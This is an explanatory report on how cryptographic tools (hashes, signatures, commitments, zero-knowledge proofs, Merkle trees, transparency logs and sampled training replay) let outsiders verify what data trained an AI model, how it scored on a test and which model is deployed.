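# Sharing AI training and test data across organisations with cryptographic verification

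## The claims an outsider would check, and the basic cryptographic tools

Cryptographic verification of AI training and testing lets one organisation show another what data went into an AI model, how the model scored on a test, or which model is running, without handing over the data, the test or the model. The methods come mostly from cryptography, the study of how to keep information secret and detect tampering with it, and partly from security features of computer chips. In May 2026 two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together over a hundred researchers and engineers to compare these methods. The report of that meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes many of them as not yet ready to deploy at scale.

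An AI model learns from training data, which consists of examples such as text, images or medical records. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. A benchmark measures the model's performance using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers.

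Most of the parties involved have information they want to keep private, often for good reasons. A data owner such as a hospital or a publisher may be legally barred from releasing its records, or may earn its income by selling them. The developer guards the model's weights, which cost a great deal to produce and which a competitor could copy in minutes, and usually guards the mix of training data as well. An evaluator, who tests models from outside, keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in the training data (known as contamination), and sometimes because they are sensitive or even classified. Users may send in private questions and see only the answers. A regulator has few secrets but must judge by what the others choose to show. Even so, demand for evidence is growing. Six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire external auditors by the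 end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Three claims and a signed statement

Much of what an outsider wants to know comes down to three claims:

- The training claim: these data produced this model.
- The score claim: this model got this score on this test.
- The deployment claim: this is the model now in use.

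The party making such a claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier.

Suppose a hospital group lets a developer use 400,000 of its chest X-rays to train a model that flags signs of tuberculosis. The group left out images from patients who refused research use, and the contract forbids the developer to add images from anywhere else. An outside evaluator runs 2,000 X-rays that no developer has seen through the developer's online service and finds that 91% of the answers are right. The developer then signs a statement that it trained model M on the group's 400,000 images and nothing else, that M scored 91% on the evaluator's test, and that M is the model now running in the group's clinics.

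The signature proves that the developer issued the statement, so the hospital group can take the developer to court over it. But every part of the statement could still be false, and an honest developer could have signed it in error. An engineer may have pointed the training program at a folder that also held a second set of images. The evaluator received 2,000 answers from a server and cannot tell whether M, a larger model or a radiologist produced them. After the test, the developer may have swapped M for a compressed version that costs less to run. The clinicians would hardly notice, because the two versions agree on most images.

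Substitutions like that last one are a real worry in the market for AI services. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries the official provider does not serve. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each provide one named model) from three of the resellers by fingerprinting, that is, sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three differed greatly from the official model. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

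Fingerprinting gives only probabilistic evidence. A match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and a reseller that passes today may change its model tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not extend their findings to the 14 resellers they did not test. Participants at the AViD workshop paid particular attention to stronger evidence for the deployment claim, which appeared technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. Such evidence would let an auditor tell whether the running model is the one evaluators tested or a modified version to which the old results no longer apply.

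### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, the file's hash. The widely used function SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of a file that contains only the character "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of a file that contains only "2" begins d4735e3a. The two hashes look unrelated even though the files differ by only one character. In its Secure Hash Standard, the US standards agency NIST calls such a function secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by trial takes about 2^128 attempts. At 300 quadrillion attempts a second, the speed of the entire Bitcoin network in 2015, that would take some 36 trillion years.

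If the hospital group gives a regulator the hash of its image archive on the day of delivery, anyone who later holds the archive can recompute the hash and see whether any bit has changed. The hash depends only on the bits, so if a technician saves the same X-ray in another file format, the hash changes completely, although a doctor would see the same picture.

A digital signature ties a message to a signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the standard schemes, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. If the hash of the message is 4, the signer computes 4^7 mod 33 = 16, where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33, and attaches 16 as the signature. The checker computes 16^3 mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the message so that its hash becomes 5, the two numbers no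 longer match. A forger who could factor 33 into 3 × 11 could work out the private key, so real keys use numbers more than six hundred digits long.

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. It does not show that the information was true when the developer signed it, which is why the statement in the hospital case proves so little.

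A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also make old signatures forgeable, because it could solve the mathematical problems that schemes such as RSA depend on. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that in December 2026 NIST said it would publish a faster timetable for retiring these schemes. US agencies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies bear on cryptography now in use, but they saw no immediate or widespread threat. NIST remained confident in its newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The choice of scheme therefore matters from the start for a training record that a regulator may want to consult in fifteen years.

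### Commitments

A hash protects the content of a long, unpredictable file, but not of a short and guessable one. If the hospital group published the hash of "patient 1172: tuberculosis", anyone could hash a few hundred likely diagnoses for patient 1172 and look for the match. A commitment closes this gap. To commit to a message m, the committer picks a long random string r and publishes

C = H(r ‖ m)

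where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". To open the commitment, the committer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute C.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties that make commitments useful. A commitment C to a message m is hiding if C reveals nothing about m, and binding if the committer cannot open C to a different message. For example, an evaluator might publish a commitment to its answer key, collect the model's answers, and then open the commitment. Hiding prevents the developer from reading the key before the model answers, and binding prevents the evaluator from changing the key after seeing the answers.

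At least one of the two guarantees, hiding the message and preventing the committer from changing it, always depends on some computation being too hard to carry out. If C hid m perfectly, some other message m′ would also fit C for a suitable string r′, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find r′ and switch messages. Developers can also use a structure called a Merkle tree to commit to a whole dataset and later open single records.

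The timing of a commitment matters as much as the mathematics, because a developer who had used forbidden images could publish a commitment to a clean dataset the day before an audit. An outsider could not reliably work out the truth from the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites information-theoretic and statistical arguments that membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model whether a given record was in its training data, cannot dependably confirm or refute that the record was used, especially for large models. It concludes that the trainer should be bound to the data and the course of training in advance. Even an early commitment, however, only fixes a dataset and does not show that the training program read it.

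### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In the standard example, a colour-blind verifier has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. The prover wants to show that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The verifier shows the prover one ball, puts both behind their back, switches them or not at random, shows one again and asks whether they were switched. If the colours differ, the prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million.

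The game has the three properties that cryptographers require. It is complete because an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. It is sound because a prover with a false statement has only a very small chance of passing, and more rounds make that chance smaller. It is zero-knowledge because the verifier already knew whether they had switched the balls, so they learn nothing from the correct answers except that the colours differ.

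Proofs about AI models have the same structure but involve more data. The prover shows that a relation R holds between a public statement x and a secret w, called the witness, without revealing w. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for certifying a model, in which the test data is part of the statement and the model is the witness. For the hospital developer, x would consist of the commitment C to the weights, the evaluator's X-rays and the score of 91%. The witness would be the weights W and the random string r. The relation holds if C = H(r ‖ W) and W gets 91% of those X-rays right. The developer has to see the X-rays to build this proof, so the evaluator's secret needs further protection.

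That statement needs the commitment. Proving only that some set of weights scores 91% would be useless, because such weights surely exist. Balan and colleagues use hashes to illustrate the difference between proving that something exists and proving that you have it. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, so at least two of the 2^257 inputs of 257 bits must share a hash. Anyone can prove that such a pair exists, even though nobody can produce one. Designers therefore ask for a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover holds the witness.

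The ball game convinces only the person who did the switching, since an onlooker might suspect the two players of agreeing on everything beforehand. A developer with thousands of users needs a proof that anyone can check. The usual method replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of the prover's own messages. The prover cannot steer this hash, and the resulting proof is a single file. Some proof systems first need a trusted party, or several parties computing jointly, to generate public starting values, so a buyer of "trustless" proofs may still be trusting whoever ran that step.

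A proof usually reveals the model's architecture, the layout of its layers, even though it hides the weights. The proof system first rewrites the computation as a circuit, a long list of elementary arithmetic steps, and the verifier has to know the circuit. Balan and colleagues suggest that where the architecture is a trade secret, a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue a certificate, but everyone else would again have to trust a third party.

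Speed is the larger obstacle. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. They propose a faster check, in which the prover commits to a record of the computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. This takes milliseconds but gives statistical assurance rather than a full proof. Given such trade-offs, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on request, sampling suits high volumes of queries, and secure hardware suits parties willing to trust the chip.

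### Linking proofs from raw data to answers

A proof about one stage of a model's life is of limited use if nobody can link it to the next stage. Balan and colleagues divide a model's life into six stages and ask what a verifier could check at each. In their scheme, "inference" means running a trained model on a new input, and "unlearning" means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model.

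| Step | What a proof would establish | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset | The items are authentic, for instance photographs with a valid camera signature | Several camera makers and editing tools already attached signed origin data |
| Extraction and analysis | The training set came from the raw set by the stated filters and conversions | No full solution; proofs for single operations such as cropping an image or filtering a table |
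| Training | The committed weights came from the committed data by the stated algorithm | Proofs for useful but limited models |
| Evaluation | The committed model reached a given score on a benchmark | Proofs for small models |
| Inference | A given answer came from the committed model | Proofs for models up to the size of GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion |
| Unlearning | The developer removed a record and its influence | A first proof system, and another approach that relied on secure hardware |

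They recommend a chain of proofs over one giant proof of everything. Each step takes in the previous step's outputs and commitments, checks the commitments, does its own work, commits to the new outputs, and proves that it did all this correctly. Engineers would have to redesign a single proof for each architecture and data format, the prover would have to prove the training again with every answer, and a proof system that is efficient for training may be slow for inference.

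In the hospital case, linking the three claims would take only two shared values, a commitment D to the 400,000 images and a commitment C to the weights. The training proof connects D to C. The score proof and the proof attached to each answer in the clinic both refer to C. If the developer swapped in a cheaper model after the test, the proofs for its answers would no longer verify against C.

Few such connections existed when Balan and colleagues surveyed the field, and they knew of no implementation that ran from end to end. The best example of a connected pair was ZkAudit, from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, with a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. When an auditor later asks a question, such as whether a rightsholder's work was in the data, the developer computes the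 answer privately and releases it with a proof that it comes from the committed material. The demonstrations covered image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Another system connected training to unlearning, so people could check that a developer had removed their data. But they had to check again after every update in case the data had been added back, and they could not tell whether the developer was serving the corrected model.

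One notable gap in the chain of verification lies between raw data and training data. A camera can sign a photograph, but the signature no longer verifies once someone crops the picture. Software can sign the cropped version, but then the verifier has to trust that software too. Proving how the training set was selected is even harder, because developers often use other AI models to filter out unwanted items, and the proof would have to cover each filter's decisions.

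The other gap is between training and inference. A proof of training confirms that an honestly trained model exists, and a proof of inference confirms that some model gave a particular answer, but a user also needs to know that the two models are the same. Outside ZkAudit, the two proofs often could not be matched directly because they use different methods to round the model's weights to whole numbers. Extra proofs could bridge the difference, but Balan and colleagues could not say whether the added computation would be practical.

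### Integrity, correctness and quality

To understand what the whole chain could guarantee if someone built it, we need to distinguish three properties that people tend to combine under the word "verified". A record has integrity if nobody has altered it. A computation is correct if the stated program ran on the stated inputs and gave the stated output. A result has quality if it is accurate on the patients who turn up, fair between them, and safe to act on.

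Hashes, signatures and commitments protect integrity, and zero-knowledge proofs establish correctness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses "computational integrity" for what this report calls correctness. It illustrates the limits of data integrity with a system that can guarantee that a program fetched its weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. The website's reputation may be a good reason to believe the report, but relying on it means judging the source, which the system's guarantee does not cover.

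If a radiologist mislabelled a thousand of the hospital's X-rays, the commitment preserves the wrong labels exactly, and the training proof confirms that the model learned from them. If the evaluator's scoring program counts a blank answer as correct, the proof certifies the inflated score. Balan and colleagues make a similar point, that training proofs can rule out manipulation of the data but still leave room for bias.

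A proof can cover quality only as a number that somebody has chosen to compute, such as accuracy on 2,000 X-rays or the gap in error rates between men and women. A developer can prove such a number to anyone without revealing the model. Even if every proof in the chain is perfect, doctors and statisticians still have to judge whether results on one evaluator's 2,000 X-rays are a good guide to results for the patients in a particular clinic.

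## Committing to a dataset and proving what is in it

A developer can commit to a billion documents by publishing a single hash of them all. But to prove to a rightsholder that one document is in the dataset, the developer would have to hand over all the others too, because the hash can only be recomputed from the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. Publishing its top value, the root, also commits the developer to the whole dataset, but the developer can then reveal one record and prove it is included without handing over the rest.

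### Building a Merkle tree

The construction, which Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, set out for AI models and datasets, consists of hashing in pairs. With eight documents, D1 to D8, the developer works as follows:

1. Hash each document. This gives eight "leaves", h1 = H(D1) to h8 = H(D8).
2. Join each pair of neighbours and hash again, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4) and so on. Four hashes remain.
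3. Do the same again to get h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash those two together and publish the result as the root.

If a level has an odd number of hashes, the developer adds a filler.

To show that D3 is in the dataset, the developer gives the verifier D3, h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes D3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, D3 was in the tree. To pass off another document as D3, the developer would need to find a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

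A proof for one of eight documents needs three hashes because 8 = 2^3, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. For 2^30 documents, a little over a billion, the root is still 32 bytes long and the proof for one document is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The verifier also needs the document's position to know which side each hash goes on. The developer computes about two billion hashes to build the tree and needs about 69 gigabytes to store it. For the hospital group's 400,000 X-rays, a proof needs 19 hashes.

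Changing a record changes only the hashes between it and the root, so an update takes little computation. Medical datasets need many updates. *ZKPROV* (2025), a proposal for proving which datasets a language model was trained on, mentions updates for new patient records and revised treatment protocols. Each update produces a new root, so a claim about training data has to specify the version it refers to.

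### Salting the records

The proof for D3 contains h4, the hash of a record that the verifier has no right to see. If D4 is short, the verifier can recover it by guessing, as with the single diagnosis in the earlier example. Even a record that contains only a date of birth, a sex and a diagnosis has only about 73 million possible values (36,525 dates in a century, two sexes and 1,000 diagnoses), and an ordinary computer can hash them all within a minute.

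The developer can fix this by making each leaf a commitment, H(r ‖ D), where D is the record and r is a random string, called a salt, chosen separately for each record. To open a record, the developer reveals only that record's salt. A single salt for the whole dataset would fail, because opening the first record would expose the salt for all the others. Separate 32-byte salts for 2^30 records take up 34 gigabytes, but the developer can instead derive them all from one secret key.

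Salting also has a drawback for outsiders. A publisher could hash its own articles and search for them in a published list of unsalted leaves, but if the leaves are salted, it has to ask the developer.

### Proving that a record is absent

Outsiders often want to confirm that something is not in the data, such as a copyrighted novel or the X-ray of a patient who refused consent. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the developer can show this only by opening every leaf. If the developer sorts the records before building the tree, opening two leaves is enough. To show that "koala" is absent from a sorted list of words, the developer opens "kiwi" at position 41 and "koi" at position 42. Because the positions are adjacent, no other word can lie between them.

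That argument assumes the whole tree is in order, which the verifier has not checked. A dishonest developer could put "koala" at position 90 and then prove both its presence and its absence. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a tree in which a record's bits determine its place. At each fork, records go one way if their next bit is 0 and the other way if it is 1. An absence proof reveals the fork where the record's path would have to continue and shows that neither branch leads to it. The verifier checks the bits along the path, so a record in the wrong place can never get a valid inclusion proof.

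Either kind of absence proof reveals other entries, since the person who asked about koalas has learned about kiwis and koi. With enough questions, they could learn the whole list. *Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003) showed how to avoid this. The prover commits to any finite set of strings by posting one short message. Later, for any string x, the prover can post a short proof of whether x is in the set, and the proof reveals nothing else.

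Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt a recent version of the idea, based on a verifiable random function, to training data. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but anyone with the matching public key can check a result, and each input has only one result that passes the check. The developer runs each record through the function to get a random-looking label, stores a salted hash of the record at that label's place in the tree, and publishes the root and the public key. When someone asks about a record, the developer computes its label, proves that the label is correct, and shows whether its place in the tree is occupied or empty. The neighbours are now random-looking labels and salted hashes, which reveal nothing about the records behind them.

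Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and answering or checking a query took tens of microseconds. The test stopped at 100 million entries because the structure had to fit in memory. Meiklejohn and colleagues think disk storage would allow billions, since WhatsApp uses the same kind of structure to manage its users' encryption keys.

The answers can still leak information when outsiders know which items tend to occur together. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge sets for lists of software components, so that a customer can ask whether a product contains a vulnerable one. Someone who knows which components depend on which can infer more from each answer. A proof that a component was absent revealed fewer than two additional components on average. Similarly, if a training dataset contains one obscure page from a well-known public collection, it probably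 contains the rest of the collection too.

### Why exact matching misses test questions

Absence proofs cover only exact strings, so an evaluator can't rely on them to rule out benchmark contamination. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The developer could prove that this question was not in the training data even if the data included a web page that rephrased it as "How long is a trip from 14:10 to 16:45?" or translated it into German. Each version has an unrelated hash, but a model that had learned one would find the others easy.

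Comparing hashes can miss even a word-for-word copy of a test question. Developers often store text as tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of words, and a different tokeniser turns the same sentence into a different series of numbers. The entries in the tree are also usually whole documents, so a forum page that quotes the question has a hash, but the question on its own has none. A developer could therefore give a valid proof that none of 2,000 test questions is an entry in a dataset whose pages contain every one of them.

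The parties can use looser matching if they agree on the rule before the developer commits. The easiest step is to store plain text in lower case without punctuation, which handles differences in tokenisation and formatting. To find questions inside longer pages, the developer could enter every run of eight consecutive words separately. A page of 1,000 words has 993 such runs, so a billion such pages would give about a trillion entries, ten thousand times as many as Meiklejohn and colleagues tested.

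The larger problem is secrecy. Anyone who can ask whether an eight-word run appears in the dataset can use the answers to reconstruct its text. If they know seven consecutive words of a private document, they can try each of 50,000 common words as the eighth until the answer is yes, then move one word along and repeat. At tens of microseconds per answer, each new word takes a few seconds. The developer would have to limit the number of questions, which might leave an auditor with too few.

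Matching runs of words still misses paraphrases and translations. To catch those, the developer could represent each record by an embedding, a list of numbers that an AI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It would then prove that no record lies within a certain distance of the question. Allen and colleagues note that ZkAudit, the system that proves answers about committed training data, lets an auditor request any function of those data, so in principle it could support this search. With 768 numbers per embedding, though, comparing one question with 2^30 records takes over 800 billion multiplications, each of which adds to the computation needed for the proof. The distance limit is also hard to choose, because a strict one misses good paraphrases and a loose one flags records that only share the question's subject. Each answer also reveals whether the private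 data contain anything on a given subject, so someone who asks enough questions could identify single records.

The evaluator loses secrecy too. In the scheme of Meiklejohn and colleagues, the developer has to see a question to compute its label, and could then train its next model on that question. An evaluator who wants to keep using a private test cannot check for contamination this way.

### Proofs about the dataset as a whole

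Some questions are about a dataset as a whole, such as whether at least 40% of the X-rays show women or whether every text has a permissive licence. *Distributional attestation* means proving the answers to such questions without revealing the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, each leaf covers an example, its label and a note of its source, licence and processing. The trainer also commits to counters, such as the number of examples with each label or in each length range.

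The same scheme can limit what a trainer draws from the dataset during an epoch, one full pass of training. The condition is

Σ M·e_t ≤ γ

where the sum runs over the steps t of the epoch. The vector e_t has a 1 for each record that the trainer selects at step t and a 0 for all others. The matrix M sorts records into groups, and γ holds the maximum for each group. Suppose an epoch draws exactly 400,000 X-rays and the hospital group sets a maximum of 220,000 for each sex. A valid proof then guarantees that at least 180,000 draws show women and at least 180,000 show men, while the exact numbers stay private.

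Ranges are safer to publish than exact counts. If the developer proves that the dataset contains 31,406 tuberculosis cases, and then proves that it contains 31,405 a day after one patient withdraws, anyone who knows which patient withdrew can infer that the patient had tuberculosis.

Similar proofs can cover how a developer trained a model. Allen and colleagues describe Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree, a simple type of model, met fairness constraints during training while keeping the tree and the data secret. All these proofs depend on what the records contain. If nobody recorded which make of scanner took each image, the developer cannot prove that the makes are balanced.

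### Signed records that travel with data and models

A root is of little use unless people know who published it and which dataset it represents. Several formats attach that information. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts for AI the signed origin data that some cameras attach to photographs. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) proposes a bill of materials for AI, which lists the components that went into a system.

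| Record | What the signature covers | Who vouches for the signer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of files and their hashes: weights, settings and, if the signer includes them, datasets | A certificate authority, an identity provider or nobody, depending on the type of key |
| C2PA credential | The hash of a dataset or of each of its files, with the sources it came from | A certificate authority |
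| TAIBOM | Separate records for data, training code, settings and weights, with links between them | Signing authorities that the scheme assumes to be honest |
| Transparency log | The root of a tree that contains every entry in the log | The log's operator confirms that an entry is there, not that it is true |

OpenSSF Model Signing lets the signer choose the type of key. A company can use a certificate, in which an authority confirms that the key belongs to that company. It can also sign with a bare key, but then users need some other way of knowing whose key it is. A third option is Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in with an account at, say, Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The developer signs, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and nobody needs the key again. The example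 commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to enter the account and login provider they expect, because a valid signature from another account doesn't show that the expected developer signed the model.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users download the certificate for checking the signatures from NVIDIA's own server, so the check works better for copies obtained from third parties than against an intruder who controls that server. When Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote, developers had used an older signing feature for fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them.

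Signing is further along for models than for datasets. The OpenSSF format can already include datasets in its list of files, but Google (2025) still described datasets as a future goal when it announced its signing tool. Maruseac's talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) outlined how signatures, bills of materials and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) could together show which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. This would work only for models whose developers had listed the dataset.

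Dataset size is a manageable problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, in 32 minutes, and signing took under a second. At that speed, one machine would need about ten days to hash a petabyte. Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks in datasets that large, but a 1% sample would miss a change to a single block 99% of the time. Faster hashing seems better. Gan and Ghodsi check data on the GPUs used for training, up to 180 times faster than their CPU-based comparison system. They attach a hash to each example because training programs shuffle examples from different providers together.

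A C2PA credential for a training set can list the training, test and evaluation portions with a hash for each, and one for a fine-tuned model can name the original model and the extra data. The C2PA guidance suggests that statistical analysis of the portions could show that nobody cherry-picked them. An analyst would need the data itself, because the hashes reveal nothing about what the portions contain.

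According to Safronov and colleagues, the established bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can mention a dataset but do not tie it cryptographically to the weights trained on it. TAIBOM adds signed links from data to training code to weights. Safronov and colleagues say it also helps detect data poisoning, but the check only compares a dataset with the hash its provider signed, so it catches a harmful example added after signing but not one already present. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on honest providers and signers, and they have yet to work out how to recall a signed record when a dataset turns out to be bad.

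Signed links also depend on what the signer chooses to state. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that they run on cheaper machines. Usually someone other than the original developer makes them. Of 198 popular collections on Hugging Face, none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the published file exactly. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files from four collections, so better records would solve much of the problem. Without them, a signature shows who published a file but not that the file came from the stated model, and someone who had planted a hidden flaw in the file could still sign it validly. Similarly, a hospital's signature on a filtered dataset does not show that the stated filter produced it.

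### Transparency logs and blockchains

A developer can sign two different commitments and show each to a different audience. Sorger and colleagues describe a supplier that gives regulators the full list of components and gives customers a cleaned-up one. They propose that the supplier post its signed commitment to a transparency log, and that each customer check that the commitment it received matches the one in the log.

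A break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 led engineers to create append-only logs of the certificates that identify websites. Each log is a Merkle tree. Its operator publishes a signed root, gives each new entry an inclusion proof, and can prove that the latest tree extends the previous one without changes. Nobody checks whether entries are true, but a company that monitors the log can spot a false entry in its name. For training data, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes posting dataset hashes in a log before training starts, so that the developer cannot rewrite the record later.

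Some researchers would instead use a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations hold copies of and add entries to by agreement. One argument for this is that a signer can set its own clock to any date, whereas a ledger preserves the order in which entries arrived (Stokes, England and Kane, *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*). An ordinary transparency log also preserves this order. However, a single operator could in theory show different versions of a log to different people, and Sigstore's log has a central operator. Josefsson (2026) argues in *Best practices for signature verification*, a post to a security mailing list, that this is not a major problem because the design relies on outside monitors and witnesses.

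With the shared ledger, no operator can refuse an entry or shut the service down alone. That could matter to rival hospitals that cannot agree on who should run a log. If they can agree, a log with independent witnesses offers nearly the same guarantee with a much simpler system.

There is little evidence from actual use. Amin (2026), in *Blockchain-Based Trusted Data Sharing Framework for Secure and Auditable AI Model Training*, simulated a design that stores hashes, owners and access rules on a ledger and keeps the data elsewhere. The ledger needed only 3 to 5 kilobytes per dataset. Amin reports 99% accuracy in detecting tampering, but this figure appears to be the share of datasets that passed the check (495 of 500, with the other five flagged as altered). Amin notes that near-perfect detection follows from the nature of hashing. The study did not measure any effect on the models.

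The design also uses smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger, to refuse access to people without permission. They control only requests that go through the system, so a researcher who already has a copy of the data can still train on it. A developer could also register ten datasets before training and point to the cleanest one after a complaint. Outsiders would see ten registrations on a blockchain or in a log, but could not tell which dataset the developer had used.

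### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment preserves any errors in the dataset, such as a radiologist's wrong label or a false licence note. If a web scraper marked a pirated novel as freely licensed, every proof about licences repeats the mistake. If a patient withdraws consent, the root still matches the old dataset and does not show that using it may have become unlawful.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that an attacker can buy an expired domain and change the content at its addresses. Hashes of the original content would reveal the swap, but if the attacker made it before anyone computed the hashes, the hashes would match the poisoned version. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes checks on AI components before release, but acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate tests of how the model behaves.

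A commitment also does not prove that a model was trained only on the committed data. A developer could prove that a benchmark is absent from the committed dataset and still have trained on every question in it from a second, uncommitted dataset. This problem is routine in fine-tuning. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that someone who adapts an existing model with a few hundred images could prove that none of them is copyrighted, and leave others to examine the original model. The proof would be sound, but the finished model would still retain whatever it had learned from billions of earlier examples.

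Finally, the developer may not have trained on the committed data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the lack of an efficient way to tie statements about training data to the resulting model as one of the field's open gaps. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that their proofs are meaningful only if the commitment matches the data the trainer used. They suggest letting a trusted party such as a regulator see the data and check the training, publishing a zero-knowledge proof of the training, or having secure hardware compute the commitment.

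## Checking training by re-running samples of it

The most direct way to check whether a developer trained a model on the committed data is to repeat the training on those data and compare the results. A full re-run costs as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that audited every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore developed ways to re-run, or replay, only a small part of the training, which the verifier chooses and the developer cannot predict.

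### The training transcript

Training is a long chain of updates. In each update, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Anyone who has the weights from before an update, the batch and the settings can repeat that update. A training transcript collects what a verifier needs to do this at any point in the run:

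- the starting weights, or the random seed that generated them
- the order in which the program drew the data, batch by batch
- the code, the settings and the seeds for any random choices during training
- checkpoints from regular intervals, with the optimiser state (running averages that many training methods carry over from one update to the next)

An early version of this scheme comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed that the developer put all these items into a Merkle tree. The check then has four steps:

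1. The developer trains the model, builds the tree and signs its root.
2. The verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. For each of these segments, the developer hands over the two checkpoints and the batches between them, with proofs that they belong to the tree.
4. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on those batches and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

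Suppose the hospital developer trains on its 400,000 X-rays ten times in batches of 80, which takes 50,000 updates. With a checkpoint every 500 updates there are 100 segments, and replaying five of them takes the verifier about 5% of the original computation. The developer must sign the root before the verifier picks the segments, because a developer who knew the choice could cheat on the other segments without being caught.

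### How much a sample catches

Call an update false if it did not follow the declared data and code. Suppose the verifier checks each update with probability p, and k updates are false. One false update escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the verifier checks 1% of updates, the formula gives these results:

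| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 300 | 95% |

A verifier who re-runs 1% of the updates has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false ones, however long the run is. Those 300 are 0.6% of the hospital developer's run and 0.03% of a run of a million updates. The longer run takes more work to check, however, because 1% of it is 10,000 updates. The same formula works for a verifier who can make only a fixed number of checks, n. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its AI workload, however large the workload is.

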